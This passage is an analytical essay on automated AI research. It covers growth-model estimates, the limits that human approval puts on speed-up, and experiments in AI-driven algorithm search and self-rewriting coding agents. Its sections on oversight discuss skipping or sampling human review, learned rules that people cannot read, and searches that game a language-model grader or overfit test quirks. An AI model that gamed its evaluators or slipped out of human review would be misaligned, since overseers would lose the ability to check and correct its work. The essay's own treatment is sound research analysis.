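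The first specification uses the total amount of computing power. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had shifted towards it so strongly that the estimate of σ was 2.58. The second specification uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

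The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is 2.58, limited computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion, and whether one happened would depend on r. If σ is near zero, an explosion on fixed hardware could happen only if proportional improvements got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

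The data are not good enough to show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments, which is an input in the second specification, stays constant. Calculating computing prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Forethought argues against the second specification by pointing out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress.

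### Where the measured progress came from

Estimates of r also assume that past gains came from research effort. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, now thinks this is partly wrong. His best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, but he considers anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms aren't different enough to explain it.

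Better data probably explains much of the difference. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with text that other models generated for training. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to copy a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training computation. But estimates of progress usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model. AI might also learn to produce better training data, so the role of data doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely, but that would be a different process from discovering better algorithms.

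Some innovations also bring large gains only at large scale. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when each used 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for training. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of which comes from two changes: the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap clearly widened with scale in the experiments themselves. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from using a few discoveries on ever more chips.

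Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, then add nothing until T increases. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and might have found other kinds if they had expected the supply to stay fixed.

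Ho's two corrections move r in opposite directions. Many estimates assumed that efficiency grew threefold a year, and using tenfold instead would roughly double r. But if much of the growth came from adding chips, r on fixed hardware would be lower. Forethought cut its estimate from 3 to 1.7 to try to allow for this, based on how much more slowly image recognition had improved at a fixed level of performance. Ho concluded that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

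More analysis of the same historical data won't help much, so Ho wants direct experiments. For example, researchers could remove innovations one at a time from large training runs, or measure how much less progress people make when they have fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents supplying the labour if human teams cost too much. A contest like the speedrun could produce such data quite cheaply. But it couldn't show which innovations help only at large scale, and only a few companies have enough chips to test that.

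### What human approval costs

Keeping AI in a tool role adds human work as an input. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue against tool AI, limits the overall speed-up to 1/h if people still do a share h of the work at the old speed. The limit is tenfold if they do 10% of the work and a hundredfold if they do 1%.

How much this costs depends on how fast the AI is. The table applies the rule to Forethought's range for the initial speed-up.

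| AI's speed-up of its own part | Overall, if people keep 1% | Overall, if people keep 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 7.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 32 times | 24 times | 7.8 times |

If people kept doing a tenth of the work while AI sped up the rest, a developer would hardly notice the delay at a twofold speed-up but would lose three quarters of the possible pace at a 32-fold speed-up. Developers would therefore feel the most pressure to drop human checks when AI was changing fastest, which is also when the checks would matter most.

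A fixed human share also breaks the feedback loop. If every experiment needs its portion of human work and the number of people stays the same, research can never exceed ten times the old pace, however good the software becomes. But each doubling still requires more work than the last. Suppose r is 1.2, λ is 1, and software used to double every six months. At the tenfold limit, the first four doublings take 18, 33, 58 and 103 days, so the software improves sixteenfold in about seven months. The fifth doubling takes 184 days, which is the old pace again, so the acceleration does not last.

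This limit applies when human work has to grow along with the research, as it does if someone must approve every script before it runs. It doesn't apply if people review only the finished result of each round, which is closer to Drexler's idea of oversight from outside the research loop. If each round ends with a two-week review, at most 26 rounds fit into a year, so Ord's result rules out an infinite rise. But if the software became twice as good in each round, 26 rounds would still make it about 67 million times better. Reviews at fixed intervals would give people regular chances to stop, but they wouldn't make the changes between reviews small enough to understand. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would directly address the size of those changes.

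The limit is also looser when AI work can partly replace the missing human work. In Tadepalli's model, once AI labour is unlimited and all the human researchers have moved to the tasks that AI can't do, the maximum speed-up is

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks left to people and σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, σ is zero and the limit is again 1/h. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, leaving 10% of tasks to people would allow a speed-up of about 370-fold. This may be realistic for a task like choosing research directions, where a great many extra experiments could make up for less human judgement. It isn't realistic for a rule that nothing runs without a person's signature, because no amount of extra testing produces a signature.

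Developers who want to keep such a rule can ease the limit in other ways. They can hire more reviewers, which increases the number of reviews but doesn't make each one faster. They can let the AI work on other ideas while it waits, though it can't build on the design under review until the review is done. They can also give reviewers AI summaries of each proposal, if they trust the summaries. Checking only a sample would have the largest effect. If reading every script takes 10% of the old working time, reading one in ten takes 1% and raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, but nobody reads the other nine before they run.

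## Experiments in which AI searches for better algorithms

Growth models have to assume how much AI can contribute to research on algorithms, but experiments can measure it directly, at least on problems where a program can score the answers. The best-documented AI system that searches for better algorithms is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has found new results in mathematics and slightly sped up the training of Google's language models.

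### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which can return more than one score. The user also marks which parts of the code AlphaEvolve may change. The first version can be very crude, as long as it runs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats one cycle, often thousands of times. In outline:

```
library = { first program and its scores }
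repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick from library
    prompt = instructions + examples + parent, all with scores
    edit   = language model's reply to prompt
    child  = parent with edit applied
    scores = evaluator's result for child
    update library, keeping good and varied programs
return best program in library
```

In one illustration, the program being improved trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy, the current version with 86.2% accuracy, and a request for a new idea. The model generates a diagnosis that the network is too small, followed by edits that add layers and change the optimizer. Each edit consists of a passage of old code and its replacement, so ordinary software can apply it. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.

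A full evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, so the evaluator can begin with small tests that need little computing and run the more demanding ones only on programs that pass.

If the library kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve avoids this by combining two older techniques. One sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each type. The other divides them into "islands", populations that develop mostly separately. A mediocre program can therefore stay in the library long enough for a later edit to turn it into a good one.

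### Earlier searches

Searches for algorithms are older than language models. Neural architecture search, including the work by Zoph and colleagues that Gwern and Drexler both cite, automated the layout of neural networks but left most of the learning method to people. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that learned best. It arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent, which people had invented decades earlier. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, replaced the random changes with a language model's suggestions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large cap sets, sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.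 But only 4 of 140 runs found it, according to Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success. Anyone can verify the result without repeating the search, by checking that no three of the 512 points are in a line.

FunSearch used millions of samples from a language model to improve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can work on hundreds of lines. Unlike FunSearch, it benefits from stronger models.

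### Matrix multiplication and other mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, including matrices of complex numbers, with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. An earlier DeepMind system found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

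AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods. Finding one is equivalent to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple arrays, each of which corresponds to one multiplication. The researchers started with a standard program that looks for short sums by gradient descent. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points, then recorded the shortest sum and how often the program reached it. After 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve had replaced the optimizer and added noise and a penalty for values far from a whole or half number. The penalty helped because the evaluator rounded the values to ensure the final method was exact. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes, though it only matched them for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

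Mathematicians soon refined the 48-multiplication method. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) reduced the method's rounding errors. They also mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve's, but it required complex numbers.

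The practical benefit is small. A program can apply the method to blocks within blocks, which for a 1,024×1,024 matrix takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, but it also takes many additions. According to formulas from Dumas and colleagues, their earlier version without complex numbers does only about 3% less arithmetic than the schoolbook method at this size, and the more accurate version does about 17% more.

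Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that ask for a mathematical object with some property as large or small as possible. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The improvements vary enormously in size:

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres known to fit around an equal central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
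| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a unit square (larger is better) | 2.634 | 2.6358 |
| Side of a hexagon that holds 12 unit hexagons (smaller is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to turn them into code. The 20% success rate is therefore for problems that experts thought would suit the method.

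### Results inside Google

Google's data centres have to assign a constant stream of jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors are useless until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms favour machines where the job would take equal shares of both. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it would take 20% of the processing power and 50% of the memory scores −3.6, so the scheduler prefers the first machine.

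Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which the previous formula would have left idle. The formula had been running for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. To multiply large matrices, a chip has to break them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. The gain did not come from the 48-multiplication method, since the tiling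 rule only changes how the chip divides up an ordinary multiplication.

This is a small but real example of AI speeding up the training of its successors. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, an estimate for language models that Eth and Davidson collected, a 1% saving equals about three and a half days of normal progress. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say the tuning work shrank from several months to days, although Google DeepMind's announcement says from weeks to days.

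Two other results from 2025 needed careful checking. AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32%, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip. The chip's designers verified the change, but software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

By 2026, chip designers at Google were using AlphaEvolve regularly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a counterintuitive circuit the system proposed is now part of the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced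 errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a hard problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also designed circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The post doesn't report how many attempts failed, so these results show that the system has many uses but not how often it succeeds.

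Google sells access to AlphaEvolve, and the same post lists results from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster. FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4%. These figures come from marketing, and they depend on how good each customer's software already was.

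### Independent tests on computer systems

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Google's infrastructure, but they can test open-source programs that work in a similar way. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley did this in two studies. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mostly used OpenEvolve, a copy of AlphaEvolve, on 11 problems in the design of computer systems. Different students ran the problems with different settings, so the study shows what such a search can find but not how reliably. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was more systematic and compared OpenEvolve with two other search programs, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems. The researchers tried each program with two language models and ran every combination three times, for 100 rounds a run.

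One problem was how to finish a job cheaply by a deadline. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount of 60–90% but can take them back at any moment. The best published method compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and, when the job is behind, takes any cheap machine available, so it can waste a lot of time setting up on machines that are soon taken back. The evolved programs track how stable the cheap machines have been and, if there is time, wait for a better one. The best program saved 7% more than the published method on average in the first study, and 6% more in the second.

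The averages for this problem are less impressive. Only the two of the six combinations of search program and model that used GEPA beat the published method on average over their three runs. A researcher who had chosen OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve might have concluded that AI couldn't improve on the published method.

Another problem directly affects the cost of running AI. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, and an operator has to spread those parts over the chips so that none is overloaded. ShinkaEvolve found a program that did this 13 times as fast as an unreleased version from a leading AI company and balanced the load equally well.

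In the second study, no combination matched the human method for sending data cheaply between clouds, where the best average cost was about 10% higher, or the human baseline for coordinating several AI agents. The best of the six combinations beat the human baseline on the other eight of the ten problems, but that count is generous because the best was picked after seeing the results. In the first study, an attempt to compress a model's parameters made its predictions 14% worse than the existing method did.

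For one scheduling problem, OpenEvolve started from a random method and arrived at the best published one. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper describing it was in the model's training data. They find the result more convincing for a variant with no published solution, where OpenEvolve did clearly better than the existing method.

Most searches cost under $30 and took a few hours. Those figures exclude the hours or days people spent defining the problem and building the evaluator. In a survey of 31 PhD students for *Barbarians at the Gate*, designing and evaluating algorithms took up about 42% of research time. By Amdahl's law, even a tool that did both instantly would make the students' research only 1.7 times as fast.

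### The model, the search or the evaluator

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems, removing parts one at a time to see which mattered. Every part they tested seemed to help. Results got worse when the model always saw the first program instead of later ones, when the prompt left out background information, and when they used only a small model.

The search procedure looks less important when compared with much simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests such methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The simplest method samples many separate programs from a model and keeps the best. A second method gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring the high scorers. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve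 on six of the nine problems, and at least as well as AlphaEvolve's published results on four. But on the 11-dimensional sphere problem it reached only 438 spheres, against AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert guidance, so the cause of that gap is unclear.

Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

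*CodeEvolve* (2025), which tested another open-source system with a fairly small model, provides some evidence on the other side. On a problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve, and with 26 circles a naive search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it. A good search procedure probably saves evaluations, especially when the model is weak, but matters less when the model is strong and evaluations take few resources.

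The choice of model affects how well the search works. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in the same search loop on eight tasks. Models that produced better answers without a search generally finished with better answers too, but some models that performed similarly without a search had very different final results. The best predictor of the final result was how often a model improved on the best answer so far. This is partly circular, since a run with more improvements usually ends with a better answer. Models that proposed more unusual solutions did no better. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

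The information an evaluator returns besides the score also affects the search. On the problem of cheap cloud machines, Cheng and colleagues saved 7.7% when the model was given only the average cost, and 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases. When it was given a full breakdown of every case, savings fell to 10.2%, probably because the model focused on quirks of the test data.

Noise in the scores is another problem. Suppose 50 programs are equally good and each score has a random error of about 4 percentage points. The winner will typically look about 9 points better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues saw something like this when they searched for scaffolds that answer questions from a mathematics competition. The winning scaffolds scored over 10 points lower on new questions, while a simple handwritten method lost only about 5. Retesting the leaders before choosing a winner helps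 but takes more evaluations. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that skipping the retest consistently made results worse, and that choosing test questions at random instead of for how informative they were hurt results even more.

People supplied much of what made these searches work, so it is easy to give the AI too much credit. For example, Cheng and colleagues explain in their account of how to write prompts that their search on the mixture-of-experts problem had stalled after 12 rounds, and that they then suggested allocating in proportion. After that suggestion, the model solved part of the problem with an old method for dividing seats in Congress among the states, a result they found striking.

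### Problems without a good evaluator

Cheng and colleagues expect such searches to work best when the change affects a small part of a system and an evaluator can rank the results reliably and with little computation. Scheduling formulas and tiling rules meet all of these conditions. Research on training large models often doesn't, because each evaluation takes too much computation. AlphaEvolve can use evaluations that take 100 computing hours because it needs only thousands of them, but no company could train thousands of models at full size to compare training rules.

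The evaluator therefore has to use small models. The search might discard an idea like the transformer in the first round, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale in the experiments that Ho described. Success at tuning kernels is thus weak evidence that the same kind of search could find another advance like the transformer.

Some goals have no evaluator. For example, nobody has a program that scores how promising a research direction is, or whether a result would change how people think about a subject. A language model could provide a score, and AlphaEvolve can use such scores for qualities like simplicity. But a search for the highest score may find results that the model rates highly even though they lack the intended quality, which is another form of evaluator gaming. Novikov and colleagues say they haven't optimised AlphaEvolve for feedback from language models.

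People chose the problem in each of these experiments, so none of them tested whether AI can choose a worthwhile one. They also chose problems for which they could write an evaluator, so the success rates don't indicate how much of AI research as a whole such a search could do.

### AlphaEvolve as a tool

AlphaEvolve is close to the tool end of the spectrum from tool to agent when judged by the five questions, although Google DeepMind calls it a coding agent.

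| Question | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|
| Who picks the problem? | People |
| Who writes the evaluator? | People |
| Who directs the search? | A fixed program, with language models proposing each edit |
| Who runs the code? | A fixed program |
| Who adopts the result? | A fixed program within the search, people beyond it |

Outside users divide the work in the same way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the first program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can also let the language model suggest and improve instructions for later prompts, which gives the model a little influence over the search beyond its edits.

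AlphaEvolve supports Drexler's view that automated AI research can do without a general agent. A fixed scaffold runs the search, no component has to keep a goal between model calls, and one of the system's discoveries has been used in training later models. The support is limited because the gain was small and because people chose the problem and decided to use the answer.

The tool role also worked well at Google, partly because engineers limited the harm a bad design could do. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that other software has already approved for the job. The tiling rule can slow a multiplication but can't change its result. For the attention kernel and the chip circuit, people could check that the new design gave the same results as the old one. All of these were object-level designs, so engineers could approve them without trusting the model that proposed them.

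## Experiments in which AI designs learning methods and search methods

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, but this was object-level work. Gains are more likely to build on each other at the meta level, where AI improves learning rules and search methods. The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued in 2019 that automating this kind of work could lead to AGI.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

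*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two routes to AGI. In the manual route, researchers invent building blocks such as attention, memory modules and optimizers, and someone eventually combines dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. Clune thought combining them would be extremely hard, because the blocks interact unpredictably and scientific incentives favor small teams that publish papers. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple program that learns how to produce AGI. It would have to learn a network's architecture, the rule by which the network learns, and the environments it learns in.

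Clune's main argument draws on the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program it by hand. They then designed features, such as edge detectors, and had a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything from images, which worked better still. Clune expected that learning algorithms, too, would go from being designed by hand to being learned. He also pointed out that evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind, so the approach can work in principle. But evolution needed what he called unfathomable amounts of computation, so its success doesn't show that people have enough computing power to imitate it.

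He considered the environments the hardest part. Programs have become superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, but no amount of Go would teach a program to drive or write poetry. Scoring environments by how much intelligence they produce wouldn't help much. If someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, every bacterium would fail, and the scores would give no guidance. A score can also mislead the search. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have led to it. The same problem affects any search guided by an evaluator's score.

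Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would probably reach AGI first, though he was very unsure and expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead for some time. They have stayed ahead. People designed the transformer and the main methods for training language models, and these models learned from human writing much of what Clune had hoped AI would learn from generated environments. But language models have made his proposal easier to try, because they can suggest sensible changes to a learning method, whereas earlier searches made random changes.

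### How to tell whether improvement compounds

An AI can get better at its task without getting better at improving AI, so researchers have to test the second ability separately. Suppose system A produces an improved version, B. The researchers then give A and B the same third system to improve, with the same budget and evaluator. If A raises the third system's score from 20 to 30 and B raises it from 20 to 35, B is the better improver, whatever A and B score on their own tasks.

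Even this would show only one round of recursive improvement. For progress to continue, B would have to produce a still better improver, C, and so on. Progress would accelerate only if each gain of a given size took less time than the one before, as it does in the growth models when r is above 1.

### A learning rule found by machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. People have designed nearly all the rules that turn those rewards into changes in the agent's parameters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, describes an early attempt to learn a whole rule from data. The rule was learned in toy environments, but agents trained with it still learned to play Atari games to some extent. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used far more computing power in *disco rl* and produced a rule that competes with the best human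 designs. They published the work in *Nature*.

Their rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. An agent with parameters θ learns by

θ ← θ − α∇L_φ(θ)

where α is the step size, ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and L_φ is the loss. A human designer would write an equation for L. Here the meta-network computes it, using its own parameters φ, from the agent's rewards and predictions.

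At first φ is random, so the rule is useless. Hundreds of agents use it in parallel, each in its own environment. The system estimates how a small change in φ would have affected their performance, adjusts φ accordingly, and repeats the process. The agents also output predictions with no preset meaning, so that the search could find a use for them. Some came to signal that a large reward was near, or how random the agent's later choices would be.

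The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then tested it unchanged on two collections of games it had not seen. They added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, including NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. On a number of benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones. The rules also improved as the researchers added more environments and made them harder and more varied, as one would expect from Clune's argument.

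Disco103 is a real advance at the meta level, but finding it did not improve the human-written procedure that adjusts the meta-network. The agents got better at games, and they don't design learning rules. Someone could try using Disco103 to train an AI that does research, but its success in games is only weak evidence that this would work.

The result also makes human inspection look less useful as a safeguard. Engineers can read and analyse Muon's formula, but Disco103's rule is a set of learned parameters, so there is no short formula to read.

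### A search that rewrites its strategy

AlphaEvolve and its imitators follow search strategies that people set in advance, including how often to refine the best program or try something different. No single strategy suits every problem. In assigning AI models to chips, for example, refining a simple rule soon stops helping, and further progress requires treating the task as a packing problem. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to rewrite the strategy during the search.

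An EvoX strategy selects an earlier program to change and others to show the model as examples. It also determines whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or any change the model likes. EvoX uses a strategy for a window of W evaluations, then gives it a score:

J = (s₁ − s₀) × log(1 + s₀) / √W

Here s₀ and s₁ are the best program's scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to make. If the gain, s₁ − s₀, is below a set threshold, a language model writes a new strategy, given the earlier strategies, their scores, and a summary of the programs found so far. The search then continues with the same collection of programs.

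EvoX started from a strategy that picked programs at random. With 100 rounds per problem, it beat OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on 96% of the mathematical and systems problems. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, against 56.2 for the best of the other search programs. Its method for sending data between clouds also cost 0.4% less than the best human method, which none of the search programs in the earlier Berkeley study had matched.

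EvoX's advantage is tiny on mathematical problems. Its circle packing is about level with AlphaEvolve's, and on a problem about spacing points it improved the best value from 4.16579 to 4.16578. Gideoni and colleagues also tested mathematical problems and found that very simple searches did almost as well as elaborate ones, so their findings conflict with EvoX's results less than they seem to. A better search strategy probably matters more on problems where more improvement is possible.

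EvoX improves the strategies it uses to find programs. The language model that writes those strategies stays the same, as do the threshold and the scoring formula, so EvoX can get better at inventing strategies only by having more examples to draw on.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent can avoid this limit in principle, because its own scaffold is code that it can edit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber earlier described a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about changes to a system built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead tested whether each change helped.

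Their system starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The fixed program tests the new agent on coding problems and keeps it if it can still edit code. As in AlphaEvolve, low-scoring agents can stay in the archive.

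After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Most of these changes also helped with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems tested, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

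The first agent was deliberately basic, and the final SWE-bench agent was only about as good as the best open-source agent that people had built. Much of the gain may therefore have come from rediscovering what human engineers already knew, although the system made these improvements without their help in a run of about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. It improved its agents quickly at first and then nearly stopped, while the full system kept improving its agents. This is close to the comparison of A with B, and it suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents. But the result depends on the agents' task being coding. Rewriting an agent is also a coding task, so practice at coding is practice at self-improvement, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent in this way.

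Even among coding agents, how well an agent scores does not always match how much its descendants improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this mismatch. The system judges each agent by the results of its whole line of descendants, or clade, an idea that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces to the biologist Huxley.

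*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the overlap. In the earlier system, people wrote the step that turns an agent's failures into instructions for its next change, and no agent could alter that step. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and can edit both. The researchers evolved hyperagents on coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some developed a lasting memory of earlier attempts and ways of tracking their own performance.

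The researchers then tested hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics on a new task, improving a system that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained effective. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. This is the clearest evidence from these systems that an AI has become better at improving AI in general, since skill at reviewing papers could hardly explain the benefit. The language models and tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

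People are also still improving the process by which agents improve themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed what an agent examines before it rewrites itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failure at a time. The new system can also show it two of its own attempts on different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

Their simplified model shows why this could help. Suppose a task needs ten features of the scaffold to work and one is broken. After a single failure, an agent guessing at random has a one in ten chance of picking the broken one. If it compares two failures with the same cause, and the two tasks depend on only three of the same features, the chance is one in three. With such comparisons, the system raised a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot without changing the model. The evolved scaffold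 also raised a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to 96.9%. These are large gains for changes to ordinary code, but researchers, not the agents, came up with the better way to learn from failures.

### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

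Because the starting program stayed the same, the test is a fair comparison of how well successive models improve a program, and the later model was far better. But the task is object-level work, since the checks require the faster program to do the same job as before. The test also can't show why the later model was better. People built that model with help from AI, and the speed-ups in the test did not produce it.

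The other test involved a learning method. AI safety researchers want to know whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, because people may someday have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The usual measure is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

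Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, and used $18,000 of computing. The result shows that the agents could turn a large budget into progress on a training problem with very little human help.

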